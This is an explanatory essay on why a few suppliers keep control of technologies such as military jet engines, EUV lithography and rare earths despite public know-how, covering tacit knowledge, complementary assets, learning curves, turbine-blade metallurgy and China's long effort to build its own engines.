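# Technologies where supply-side leverage survived widespread diffusion of know-how

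## Control of a technology whose principles are public

Some technologies, such as the jet engine, stay in the hands of a few suppliers long after the knowledge behind them has become public. The basic physics of a jet engine is simple. A compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor before rushing out the back and pushing the aircraft forward. Engineers in Germany and Britain had worked this out by the early years of the Second World War, and textbooks have explained it for some eighty years. Yet *Powering Proliferation*, a study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts only a handful of countries whose industries can develop, test and manufacture military jet engines. Any other country that wants a modern fighter has to buy the engine from a supplier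 that may refuse to sell.

A similar gap between public knowledge and capability exists for the ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, precision machine tools, the purified chemicals that Japanese firms sell to chipmakers, and China's processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Governments care about this gap because suppliers can withhold these products and services.

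### Four meanings of "having" a technology

The claim that a country has a technology can mean that its engineers know the principle, that they have built one working example, that its factories can produce reliable units in quantity, or that they can do so at a competitive price. People often conflate these meanings, which causes much of the confusion about technological catch-up.

Diffusion, the spread of knowledge through publication, licensing, hiring, reverse engineering or theft, can fully convey a technology's principle, but it helps much less with making a reliable product. A prototype engine has to run for a while under its builders' supervision, with little regard to cost, while a production engine has to run for years in the hands of people who have never met its designers. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, write in *China's Rise and Modern Military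 Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a 0.1 percent probability of failure is too high for the engine of a single-engine fighter.

Cost is a separate barrier. Soviet engine makers could design and build engines, but they never had to make a profit. According to Holderness and colleagues, the Russian firms kept their knowledge but lost production capability when the subsidies ended after the Soviet Union broke up. Even help from an established maker may not close the gap quickly. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and the machinery to make its Spey engine. Chinese production was expected to take about ten years but took about thirty. Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Another part is complementary assets, the things an inventor needs besides the idea, such as suppliers, test data and service networks.

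Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that the gap has been widening. Weapons have grown so much more complex since the late nineteenth century, they argue, that the best of them have become harder to copy despite globalization and better communications. This contradicts the general assumption among international relations scholars that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" and can catch up cheaply by copying what the leader paid to discover. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, the big-gun ship that had made earlier designs obsolete, while China a century later was still struggling to bring its fighters up to the American standard. Two cases are too few to establish a law about all technology, and the Chinese case was unfinished when Gilli and Gilli wrote. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the thesis within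 the year in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Still, one slow and expensive failure to catch up is enough to refute the assumption that a rich and determined latecomer always catches up soon.

### From scarcity to leverage

A scarce capability can be used for political ends when others need what it produces. Supply-side leverage is the ability to change another party's behaviour by granting or withholding something it needs. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can hurt buyers by withholding its output, which the buyers cannot soon replace. Replacement time is the number of years a cut-off buyer needs to obtain an adequate substitute at tolerable cost. The words "adequate" and "tolerable" matter because a buyer can often get something worse within months, or something as good at a ruinous price.

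The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His case was Nazi Germany, which had arranged its trade with its neighbours so that an interruption would hurt them more than it hurt Germany. Both sides gained from the trade, but not equally, and the side that could more easily do without it could make demands. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, in which a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shifts its purchases towards reliable partners. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, says that economists ignored the book for decades, and points out that the two effects reinforce each other, because a country that feels another's influence will start building up its own supply. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reduces Hirschman's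 criterion to how well a country could find substitutes, as buyer and as seller, if the trade stopped.

This kind of leverage exists only when there are few suppliers, buyers cannot replace them quickly, and a supplier is both able and willing to withhold supply. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) gives a similar list for what he calls true chokepoints: one country or a close coalition has a near-monopoly, there is no substitute in the short term, and the harm falls mostly on the target.

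Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that power rises much faster than market share as the share nears 100 percent. At 95 percent, they write, the target has almost no alternative, while at 85 percent it has a meaningful one and the leverage falls rapidly. Arithmetic shows part of the reason. Suppose a buyer uses a tenth of the world's output of an input. If a hostile coalition controls 95 percent of supply, the remaining producers can cover at most half of the buyer's needs, even if they abandon every other customer. If the coalition controls 85 percent, they could cover all of them. In a research paper, the three also conclude that countries could gain much security by diversifying their sources in a few key sectors, without a general retreat from trade.

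Fishman's examples do not fit these thresholds neatly. He counts AI chips as a chokepoint because one American firm, Nvidia, has more than 85 percent of the market, but Clayton and colleagues see leverage disappearing at about that share. Both views can be right, because market share does not measure how good the alternatives are or whether their makers can expand production. If the other 15 percent is inferior products from factories already running at full capacity, the buyer's position is closer to the 95 percent case.

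The speed of substitution varies even more than market share. In January 2020 China supplied roughly three-quarters of the medical masks Americans used, and domestic producers less than a tenth. When China curbed exports at the start of the pandemic, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make and need little capital, so supplies were plentiful by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A typical rare-earth mining project, by contrast, takes nine years to reach production. The mask shortage did real damage for a few months, and during that time a supplier would have had some leverage to press a demand that the United States could meet in a week, though not to hold it to a promise for ten years. Fishman's conclusion that masks were never a chokepoint is therefore slightly overstated.

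The ability to withhold access depends partly on law. The most influential modern account comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who coined the term "weaponized interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman argue that new users join the networks that others already use, so money and information end up flowing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everyone) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). One such hub is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions,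 which carried more than 6.5 billion messages for some 11,000 institutions in 2016. A state with a hub on its territory also needs domestic institutions that let it order the hub to share information or exclude others. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies together had what they needed to cut a country off from SWIFT. For the internet, the United States could oblige American firms to hand over information but had no institutions for excluding other states.

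A jet-engine factory is not quite a hub in the way SWIFT is. Banks stay with SWIFT because all the other banks use it, whereas an air force stays with its engine supplier because hardly anyone else can make the engine, so a theory about networks may not cover manufacturing. The point about jurisdiction and institutions still applies, since a government can use a firm's monopoly only if it can tell the firm whom not to serve. Governments other than Washington can also use this method, and Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* describes the United States as now being subjected to it.

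A supplier able to withhold a technology may not be willing to, and its willingness can change without any change in the technology. The Soviet Union refused for decades to sell weapons to China, largely for political reasons. Post-Soviet Russia, with its engine industry short of money, began making large sales in the 1990s. Carrying out a threat may also do too much harm to the country making it. The Trump administration exempted the vast majority of Canadian imports from its 25 percent tariff, even though Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States. Fishman's explanation is that American carmakers, refineries and power grids depend on those imports. The United States was using access to its market as leverage, not supply, but a supplier whose own economy depends on its sales faces the same restraint.

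### Commercial dominance and leverage

A dominant firm earns profits whether or not its customers could manage without it, but its leverage depends on what happens to them when it stops selling. A supplier can therefore have high profits and little leverage, or the reverse. A country that cornered the world furniture market would earn a lot of revenue but would struggle to coerce anyone, since others could soon build their own factories.

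The opposite case is a small trade that gives the supplier a large threat. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an upstream input usually makes up so little of the final product's cost that a higher price barely matters. The danger is losing the input. China earned about \$3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one of these elements, neodymium, would reduce the country's output by more than \$600 billion. That estimate is startlingly high, but even a hundredth of it would exceed what China earned from the exports.

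### A test of survival

To judge whether control over a technology has survived the spread of knowledge about it, four questions are useful:

1. How long have the principles been public?
2. How much have others spent on catching up?
3. What share of the market do the incumbents still hold?
4. Does withholding still hurt?

A monopoly may last only because its market is too small for anyone else to want, in which case its age is not evidence of strength. Better evidence comes from a catch-up effort, a funded programme by a state or firm to make for itself what a chokepoint supplier controls. The years and money spent on the effort show whether it was a serious attempt, and market share shows how far it has succeeded commercially.

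Market share alone can be a misleading measure of leverage, however, because incumbents can keep their share of the world market while losing much of their leverage over one determined target. After invading Crimea in 2014, for example, Russia expanded its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones, while the dollar remained dominant in world finance. When the United States and its partners imposed sweeping sanctions in 2022, the effect was somewhat muted, which Clayton and colleagues attribute partly to the alternative Russia had built.

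Whether withholding supply still hurts the target is also the hardest of the four to observe. Clayton and colleagues note that the most powerful threats are never carried out, because the target complies. The observable record therefore over-represents threats that did not work, which makes a failed embargo weaker evidence against leverage in general. Where nobody has yet withheld supply, we have to rely on an estimate of how long the target would take to replace it.

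Artificial intelligence researchers publish many of their methods, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has released. Running the model at scale and training its successor still require chips, which weakens the common argument that this openness makes controlling the supply of AI futile. That argument is stronger for AI than for jet engines, because a downloaded model is a finished product, while a textbook on turbines gives only the principle. Akimitsu measured how concentrated each layer of the AI stack is, from minerals and chipmaking tools up to the models, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which Hirschman devised to study the trading power of nations. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers, so a single supplier scores 10,000. Usage of the leading models scored about 1,150, equivalent to about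 nine firms of equal size, while the machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000. Akimitsu cautions that a high score indicates a bottleneck only where substitution is hard. The index also does not measure how many years a substitute would take to build.

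## Why written knowledge is not enough

How long it takes to build a substitute depends partly on how much of the necessary skill people can learn from documents. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, said that we know more than we can tell. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give riding a bicycle as an example. Most people can ride one, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

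Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi, two social scientists at Edinburgh, write that even experienced scientists sometimes need either face-to-face instruction or a long period of trial and error to get a procedure to work. A supplier can refuse to teach its competitors but can't stop them from learning by trial and error, so tacit knowledge usually delays them, and the important question is how long the delay lasts.

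### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed one such skill from laboratory to laboratory. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere. It was difficult to send an even electrical discharge through dense gas without causing a spark. The Canadians managed it with very short pulses fired across the laser's axis instead of along it, which is why the device is called a "transversely excited atmospheric" or TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

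In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later those of the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. The skill passed between laboratories through twelve links, four of which involved someone moving for a long stay. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

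Authors left some things out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some hosts likewise answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Authors also left things out because they did not know those things mattered. In one laboratory, success depended on the inductance of a transformer (its tendency to oppose changes in current), which people at the time thought insignificant. Another laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. But a second British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

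This difference matters for industrial espionage. A thief can steal what an engineer is hiding, but not what the engineer has never noticed.

Collins admits that he chose a case that suited his argument, since the field was new and the work experimental. The case also shows that tacit knowledge can be a fairly weak barrier on its own. A British government laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, apparently through their own efforts. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory still telephoned its authors first, then changed the electrode material. Two Canadian firms were soon making the laser for sale.

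Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, a measure of how long a crystal keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. They succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other's laboratories.

### Losing a skill

People can lose a skill they hold only through practice. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could therefore be uninvented, contrary to common belief, though only in a qualified sense because people could still reinvent them. In their view, if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the physics would stay in the textbooks but the skill would die with the designers. Anyone who wanted the weapons again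 would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. Even a ban on nuclear tests might start this loss.

Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States repeatedly failed to remake a warhead material that it had produced in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22 stealth fighter, which had ended six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. Much of that money would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers, so only part of the estimate reflects lost skill.

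Keeping control of a technology therefore depends on continued practice. A government that forbids a firm to sell to its largest customer also takes away some of the work that keeps the firm's employees skilled.

### Complementary assets

Tools, suppliers and service networks matter even when everyone has the skill. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) examines why inventors often lose the profit from their inventions to customers and imitators. It begins with how easily others can copy the idea. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, illustrates this with the formula for Coca-Cola, which its owner can keep secret, and the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems that anyone who reads about it can use. Teece argues that most inventions are hard to protect and that competitors can often design around a patent at modest cost.

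Firms first compete on design. Once the market settles on one design, they compete on price, and any firm that wants to sell in quantity needs factories, distribution and after-sales support. Some of these assets are generic, such as a running-shoe factory, which needs little more than new moulds for the soles to make a new model. Others are useful for only one product, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine, and their owners lose the investment if the product fails.

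If everyone can copy the idea, it earns its inventor little. Generic factories also earn little, because there are plenty of them. The profit goes to whoever owns the specialised asset that the others need and cannot build quickly. In the extreme case, a firm with a complete monopoly over such an asset could take all the profit.

EMI, a British electronics and record company, invented the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. American hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide, while its competitors General Electric and Technicare already had the staff and reputation to do so. EMI lost its market lead within six years and left the business in the eighth year. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business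 forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

EMI lost money, but nobody was coercing it. One of Teece's examples from the petrochemical industry is closer to supply-side leverage. A firm licenses a chemical process to a plant owner and also supplies the catalyst. The owner can analyse the catalyst, but its most important properties come from its physical structure, and the analysis does not reveal how to produce that structure. So the owner has the plant, the licence and much of the know-how, but still has to keep buying catalyst. If the owner breaks the contract, the licensor can cut off the supply and possibly close the plant.

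Complementary assets do not always protect incumbents. EMI invented the CT scanner, but General Electric entered the market later and won because it had a better service network. A supplier that invented a technology but depends on others for manufacturing may be in EMI's position.

### Learning by doing

Teece adds that scale and learning become much more important once a design has settled. The standard formula for learning is Wright's law, after the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936:

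cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units a firm has made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the unit cost falls. Each time Q doubles, the unit cost falls by the same percentage. If it falls by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32.

Suppose unit cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. An incumbent that has made 16 times as many units as an entrant is four doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of the entrant's. If the incumbent sells at cost, an entrant that matches the price loses about 59 cents of every dollar it spends on production.

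The incumbent's lead shrinks if the entrant can keep selling. Suppose the incumbent has made 16,000 units and the entrant 1,000, and each makes another 1,000. The entrant has doubled its total, so its unit cost falls by 20 percent. The incumbent has added only a sixteenth to its total, so its unit cost falls by about 2 percent and is now about half of the entrant's. The entrant's main problem is therefore finding buyers for a thousand overpriced units. A government can solve this with subsidies or by telling domestic firms to buy. An embargo also helps, because customers who cannot get the incumbent's product have to turn to the entrant.

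This calculation assumes that both firms started with the same first-unit cost and learned nothing from each other. An entrant that hires experienced staff, or buys machines that other people's experience has improved, starts at a lower cost. The formula also covers only cost, not whether the entrant's product is good enough to use.

### Complexity and imitation

Gilli and Gilli are mainly concerned with quality. They argue that imitation gives a latecomer an advantage only if its existing industry can use foreign designs and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly. Both conditions held for the great powers around 1900, but neither holds for today's most complex weapons.

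A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Any component may interfere with another, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Gilli and Gilli loosely call this growth exponential. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so a thousand times as many parts gives a million times as many pairs, which is daunting even if most never interact.

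Production has also become more specialised. During the First World War Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. No car factory could deliver a reliable stealth aircraft that quickly, because its radar protection can fail when three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Horowitz, later one of Gilli and Gilli's critics, had expected the opposite trend, warning that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make military technology "lootable".

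The know-how is now spread across many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. An engineer who defects today can bring only a fraction of the project's know-how.

In Gilli and Gilli's comparison of German battleships with Chinese fighters, Germany caught up faster than China despite having less access to foreign technology. When Britain commissioned the Dreadnought in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design and obstructed German research on turbines. Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11, even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and six inches of Krupp armour was about as effective as eight inches of British plate.

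China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with a much faster-growing economy and far better access to foreign technology. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. The resulting aircraft, the J-20, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in its stealth, its electronics and above all its engines. It was not especially cheap either. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, although it works out to 16 to 30 percent at the prices they cite ($100–120 million, against $143 million for the F-22).

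Some of the difference between five years and twenty must come from how far behind each country started, which weakens the comparison. Germany had some of the best steel and chemical firms in the world, and Gilli and Gilli themselves credit these firms with much of Germany's success. China in the 1990s could build only fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

Japan is a better test because its industry was stronger in the later period than in the earlier one. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built warships, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in much of high technology and had worked with American weapons makers for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much. The small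 production run may explain some of the cost, but not the performance.

### Theft, hiring and good-enough copies

In Gady's interview with Gilli and Gilli for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli said that having foreign designs is much better than not having them. But stolen files may be out of date, contain instructions that outsiders cannot understand, or lack the production procedures, and the copier has to work out the rest through testing. Gilli and Gilli deny in their article that theft lets a country catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

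In 1985, the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology could save Soviet weapons researchers up to two years on advanced projects and up to five on early ones, according to *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019). More than 5,000 projects a year benefited in the early 1980s. Despite this large gain, the Soviet Union fell further behind.

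Cheung and colleagues rate China's achievements more highly, attributing the "remarkable turnaround" of its defence industry above all to foreign technology and a growing ability to absorb it. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) likewise credits this strategy with most of the Chinese military's capabilities, but notes that advanced technologies remain difficult to copy. MITRE's position is therefore close to Gilli and Gilli's. Copying can take a country most of the way to the technological frontier, and the argument about complexity concerns the distance that remains.

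A supplier has more to fear from rivals hiring its staff than from theft, because people bring their tacit knowledge with them. Cheung and colleagues point out that Japanese and South Korean firms caught up with the help of "know-how contracts", which gave them blueprints, access to manufacturing and exchanges of personnel. One engineer knows only a fraction of what is needed, so a rival that recruits a whole team is a greater threat than a single defection. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, now work in China, which raises that possibility. Even a complete team would arrive without its old suppliers and test equipment.

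Mauro Gilli told Gady that some production techniques require years of experience, however much a country wants them. He was answering the most common objection from political scientists, that a country with enough political will finds a way. Shipyard workers, for instance, need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their best productivity. Gilli's answer is sound against anyone who expects quick results, but it leaves open the possibility that a patient country will succeed.

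The most important objection for leverage is that a copy may not have to match the original. Gady raised a version of it, noting that an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars or less, while the American aircraft carrier it threatens costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that China was building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. He also said that earlier predictions that cheap drones would spread quickly and widely looked "surreal" in hindsight. That judgement has not held up, since both sides in Ukraine have come to rely on enormous numbers of them. And a buyer who has lost his supplier needs only an adequate substitute. China could fly the J-20 without American permission, even though it was inferior to the F-22.

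Later developments have also tested the thesis. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned in the year of the debate that China might match American technology, which the Soviet Union never did. By 2021 the US Defense Department, quoted by MITRE, placed China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West or even surpassed it, but it is an opinion piece that relies on a Pakistani officer's boast about shooting down Indian aircraft. Gilli and Gilli also assumed that artificial intelligence could only complement human intuition in design, an assumption that looks much less safe now.

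None of this outright refutes the claim that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, because success after decades of heavy spending is consistent with it. If a country with a weak start matched a highly complex system within a few years, that would be evidence against the claim. But governments that rely on a chokepoint lose their leverage once another country catches up, even if the effort was slow and expensive.

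## Jet engines

China has been trying to build modern jet engines since the 1970s, using foreign licences, Russian imports, espionage and, according to Holderness and colleagues, billions of dollars. It now makes the engines for most of its new fighters but still imports those for its airliners, largely because airliner engines have to withstand the same extreme heat for longer.

### Gas hotter than the melting point

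Nearly all modern fighters and airliners use a turbofan, a jet engine with a large fan at the front. In an airliner's engine, about nine-tenths of the air from the fan flows around the core and produces most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where the compressor squeezes it to around forty times its original pressure, heating it to more than 800 K (about 530°C). Burning fuel then heats it to 1,800 K or more. The turbine drives both the fan and the compressor.

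The first row of turbine blades is the hardest part to make. The blades are made of nickel alloys that begin to melt at roughly 1,600 K, and the gas around them is hotter than that. Spinning also puts them under great load. If a 200-gram blade sits 35 centimetres from the axis of a shaft that turns 12,000 times a minute, the disc that holds it has to pull on it with a force of about 110 kilonewtons, the weight of eleven tonnes.

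A maker with inferior blades can make its engine last longer by burning less fuel and keeping the gas cooler. But cooler gas does less work per kilogram of air, so the engine produces less thrust for its weight and usually has worse fuel economy. If the maker runs the gas hotter instead, the engine wears out sooner.

Metal under a steady load at high temperature slowly stretches until it breaks, a process that engineers call creep. It speeds up roughly exponentially as the metal gets hotter. In 1952 two engineers at General Electric, Larson and Miller, published a simple relation that engineers still use to estimate how long a part will last:

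T × (20 + log t) = constant

Here T is the temperature of the metal in kelvin, t is the number of hours until it breaks, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant depends on the alloy and the load. The number 20 is a rule of thumb that fits many alloys fairly well.

Take a blade that breaks after 1,000 hours at 1,300 K. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so the constant is 1,300 × 23 = 29,900. At 1,320 K, 20 + log t equals 29,900 / 1,320, or 22.65, which makes t about 450 hours. A temperature increase of 1.5 percent has cost the blade more than half its life. The same calculation gives these figures for other temperatures:

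| Temperature of the metal | Hours until the blade breaks |
|---|---|
| 1,230 K | about 20,000 |
| 1,280 K | about 2,300 |
| 1,300 K | 1,000 |
| 1,320 K | about 450 |
| 1,335 K | about 250 |
| 1,400 K | about 23 |

Some years ago Holderness and colleagues reported that Chinese engines lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones. In this example, a difference of 35 K is enough to produce a gap that large. Corrosion and repeated heating and cooling also wear out real engines, so we can't use the example to estimate how far behind Chinese blades were. But it shows how a maker could come within a few percent of the leader's temperatures and still have a far worse engine.

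A short engine life matters more for an airliner than for a fighter. China's narrow-body airliner, the C919, flew an average of 6.5 hours a day in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). At that rate, an engine that lasts 1,000 hours would wear out in five months, while the same engine would last more than six years in a fighter that flies 150 hours a year.

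### Making a blade

Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, or grains. At high temperatures the boundaries between grains are weak, because atoms move easily along them and cracks open at boundaries that lie across the direction of pull. Engineers first learned to cast blades with the grains running lengthwise, then to grow each blade as a single crystal with no boundaries. Airliners have flown with single-crystal blades since the early 1980s.

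To make a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry forms a wax copy of the blade around a ceramic core, covers it with layers of ceramic and melts out the wax. Workers fill this mould with molten alloy in a vacuum furnace, then lower it slowly out of the hot zone so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow at the cold base, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through to fill the mould. If the mould moves too fast, or heat escapes sideways, stray crystals form and the foundry has to scrap the blade.

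Any metallurgy student can learn this principle, but the right speed depends on the alloy, the blade's shape and the furnace, and foundries find it largely by making bad blades. This experience determines their yield, the share of blades that work. A competitor who cuts open a finished blade can measure the alloy and confirm that the blade is a single crystal, but can learn much less about the furnace settings.

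After casting, a caustic solution dissolves the ceramic core and leaves a maze of channels inside the blade. Air from the compressor flows through them and out of tiny holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. This air is hotter than 800 K, but about a thousand degrees cooler than the surrounding gas. If the core shifts slightly during casting, one wall of the blade comes out too thin. More cooling air would help, but the engine uses energy to compress it, so using more wastes fuel.

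A thin ceramic coating further protects the blade. Ceramic and metal expand by different amounts when heated, so every flight strains the bond between them, and the manufacturer has to give the coating a structure that can flex. If the coating came off and the blade in the example became 100 K hotter, its life would fall from 1,000 hours to about 23.

The disc that holds the blades runs cooler than they do, but its failure is more dangerous. An engine's casing can usually contain a broken blade but not a burst disc, so regulators limit how many flights each disc may make. Manufacturers form many of the hottest discs from nickel powder, and a speck of contamination can start a crack. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney, one of the world's most experienced engine makers, disclosed that contaminated powder had got into discs for Airbus A320neo engines. Airlines had to ground hundreds of aircraft while they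 waited for inspections and new parts. Even a firm that has mastered a process can lose control of it, though an incumbent has the service network and the money to recover.

### After the prototype

An engine that runs well on a test stand still needs certification before an airline can use it. Certification is aviation's form of qualification, a customer's or regulator's testing of a part or material before it may enter production or service. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, describes the process for China's new civil engine. The regulator checks how the engine copes with high altitude, ice, water and bird strikes. Once the engine is certified, the regulator must approve the aircraft again, because a new engine changes the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the interaction with the flight controls. The regulator also reviews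 the factory's quality control.

Some evidence can come only from a fleet in service. American regulators, for example, generally expect engines to shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 engine-hours before they let a twin-engine airliner fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no shutdown in N engine-hours would be e^(−N/50,000), which drops to 5 percent at about 150,000. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying 6.5 hours a day would need more than three years to reach that total. Regulators may accept extra testing in place of some of this experience. Durability takes even longer to observe, since an engine flying 6.5 hours a day needs more than eight years to reach 20,000 hours.

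The C919 itself is still collecting this kind of evidence, even with a proven Western engine. The first C919s went in for deep maintenance in 2026, and the checks should supply data on long-term durability (Chen, 2026, *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*). By July, European test pilots were finishing their flights and had found no major hardware risks, but nobody could say when Europe would certify the aircraft (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*). Certification matters for exports, and a Malaysia Aviation Group executive said Western approval would improve the aircraft's chances (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

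Airlines also need spare parts and overhauls for as long as they fly the engine. Engine makers often sell new engines at a heavy discount and earn their profit on parts and overhauls, so an entrant has to match a discounted price without income from engines already in service. It also has to build repair shops before it has many engines to repair.

China's main supplier of civil jet engines is CFM International, a joint venture of the American firm GE Aerospace and the French firm Safran. In November 2026 China Eastern Airlines chose CFM's LEAP-1A engine for 101 new Airbus jets, along with spare engines and long-term services, according to *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets* (Comoglio, 2026). Some overhaul work takes place in China, but not independently of CFM, which owns a repair shop in Sichuan jointly with Air China, according to GE Aerospace's *SSAMC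 becomes first CFM LEAP Premier MRO shop in China* (2026). Other engines go abroad for repair, often enough that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to replace individual export licences for such shipments with simple registration, according to Xinhua's *China proposes adjustments to export rules for dual-use aviation items* (2026).

### The Spey

China's first attempt to learn from a Western engine maker went badly, partly because of the method it chose. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company agreed to produce the Rolls-Royce Spey, which powered the British version of the F-4 Phantom fighter. According to Cheung and colleagues, the company received equipment and training, including lathes, milling machines, test equipment and short courses in Britain for 400 engineers and workers.

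The company agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from kits that Rolls-Royce supplied. It planned to take a few apart and copy them. It also kept the Rolls-Royce experts out of the factory, so Chinese engineers went to their hotels to ask them questions. The experts were baffled, and pointed out that the way to master engine production was to produce engines in series.

In 1980 China proposed jointly developing a new version of the Spey, but Rolls-Royce saw no market for an improved version of an obsolete engine. Cooperation became closer only in the 1990s, and in 1996 Rolls-Royce and its Chinese partner set up a joint factory for turbine blades and other civil engine parts. Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys in 2001, and in 2003 China announced that it had certified its own version, the WS-9. Reaching series production took more than thirty years. Cheung and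 colleagues date it to the late 2000s, while Holderness and colleagues say the production line took until 2013 to turn out homegrown engines.

Those thirty years are weak evidence of what a determined country can achieve, because China made only a limited effort for much of that time. Cheung and colleagues blame the failure chiefly on a lack of support from the leadership, which put nuclear weapons and missiles first. The Cultural Revolution then disrupted the industry, and military budgets fell in the 1980s. Over twenty years China spent 150 million yuan developing the WP-6, the main engine of its fighters at the time. That was about 5 percent of the cost of a comparable Western programme. As late as 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had five specialists in aircraft engines, most of them retired.

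### Chinese engines for Chinese fighters

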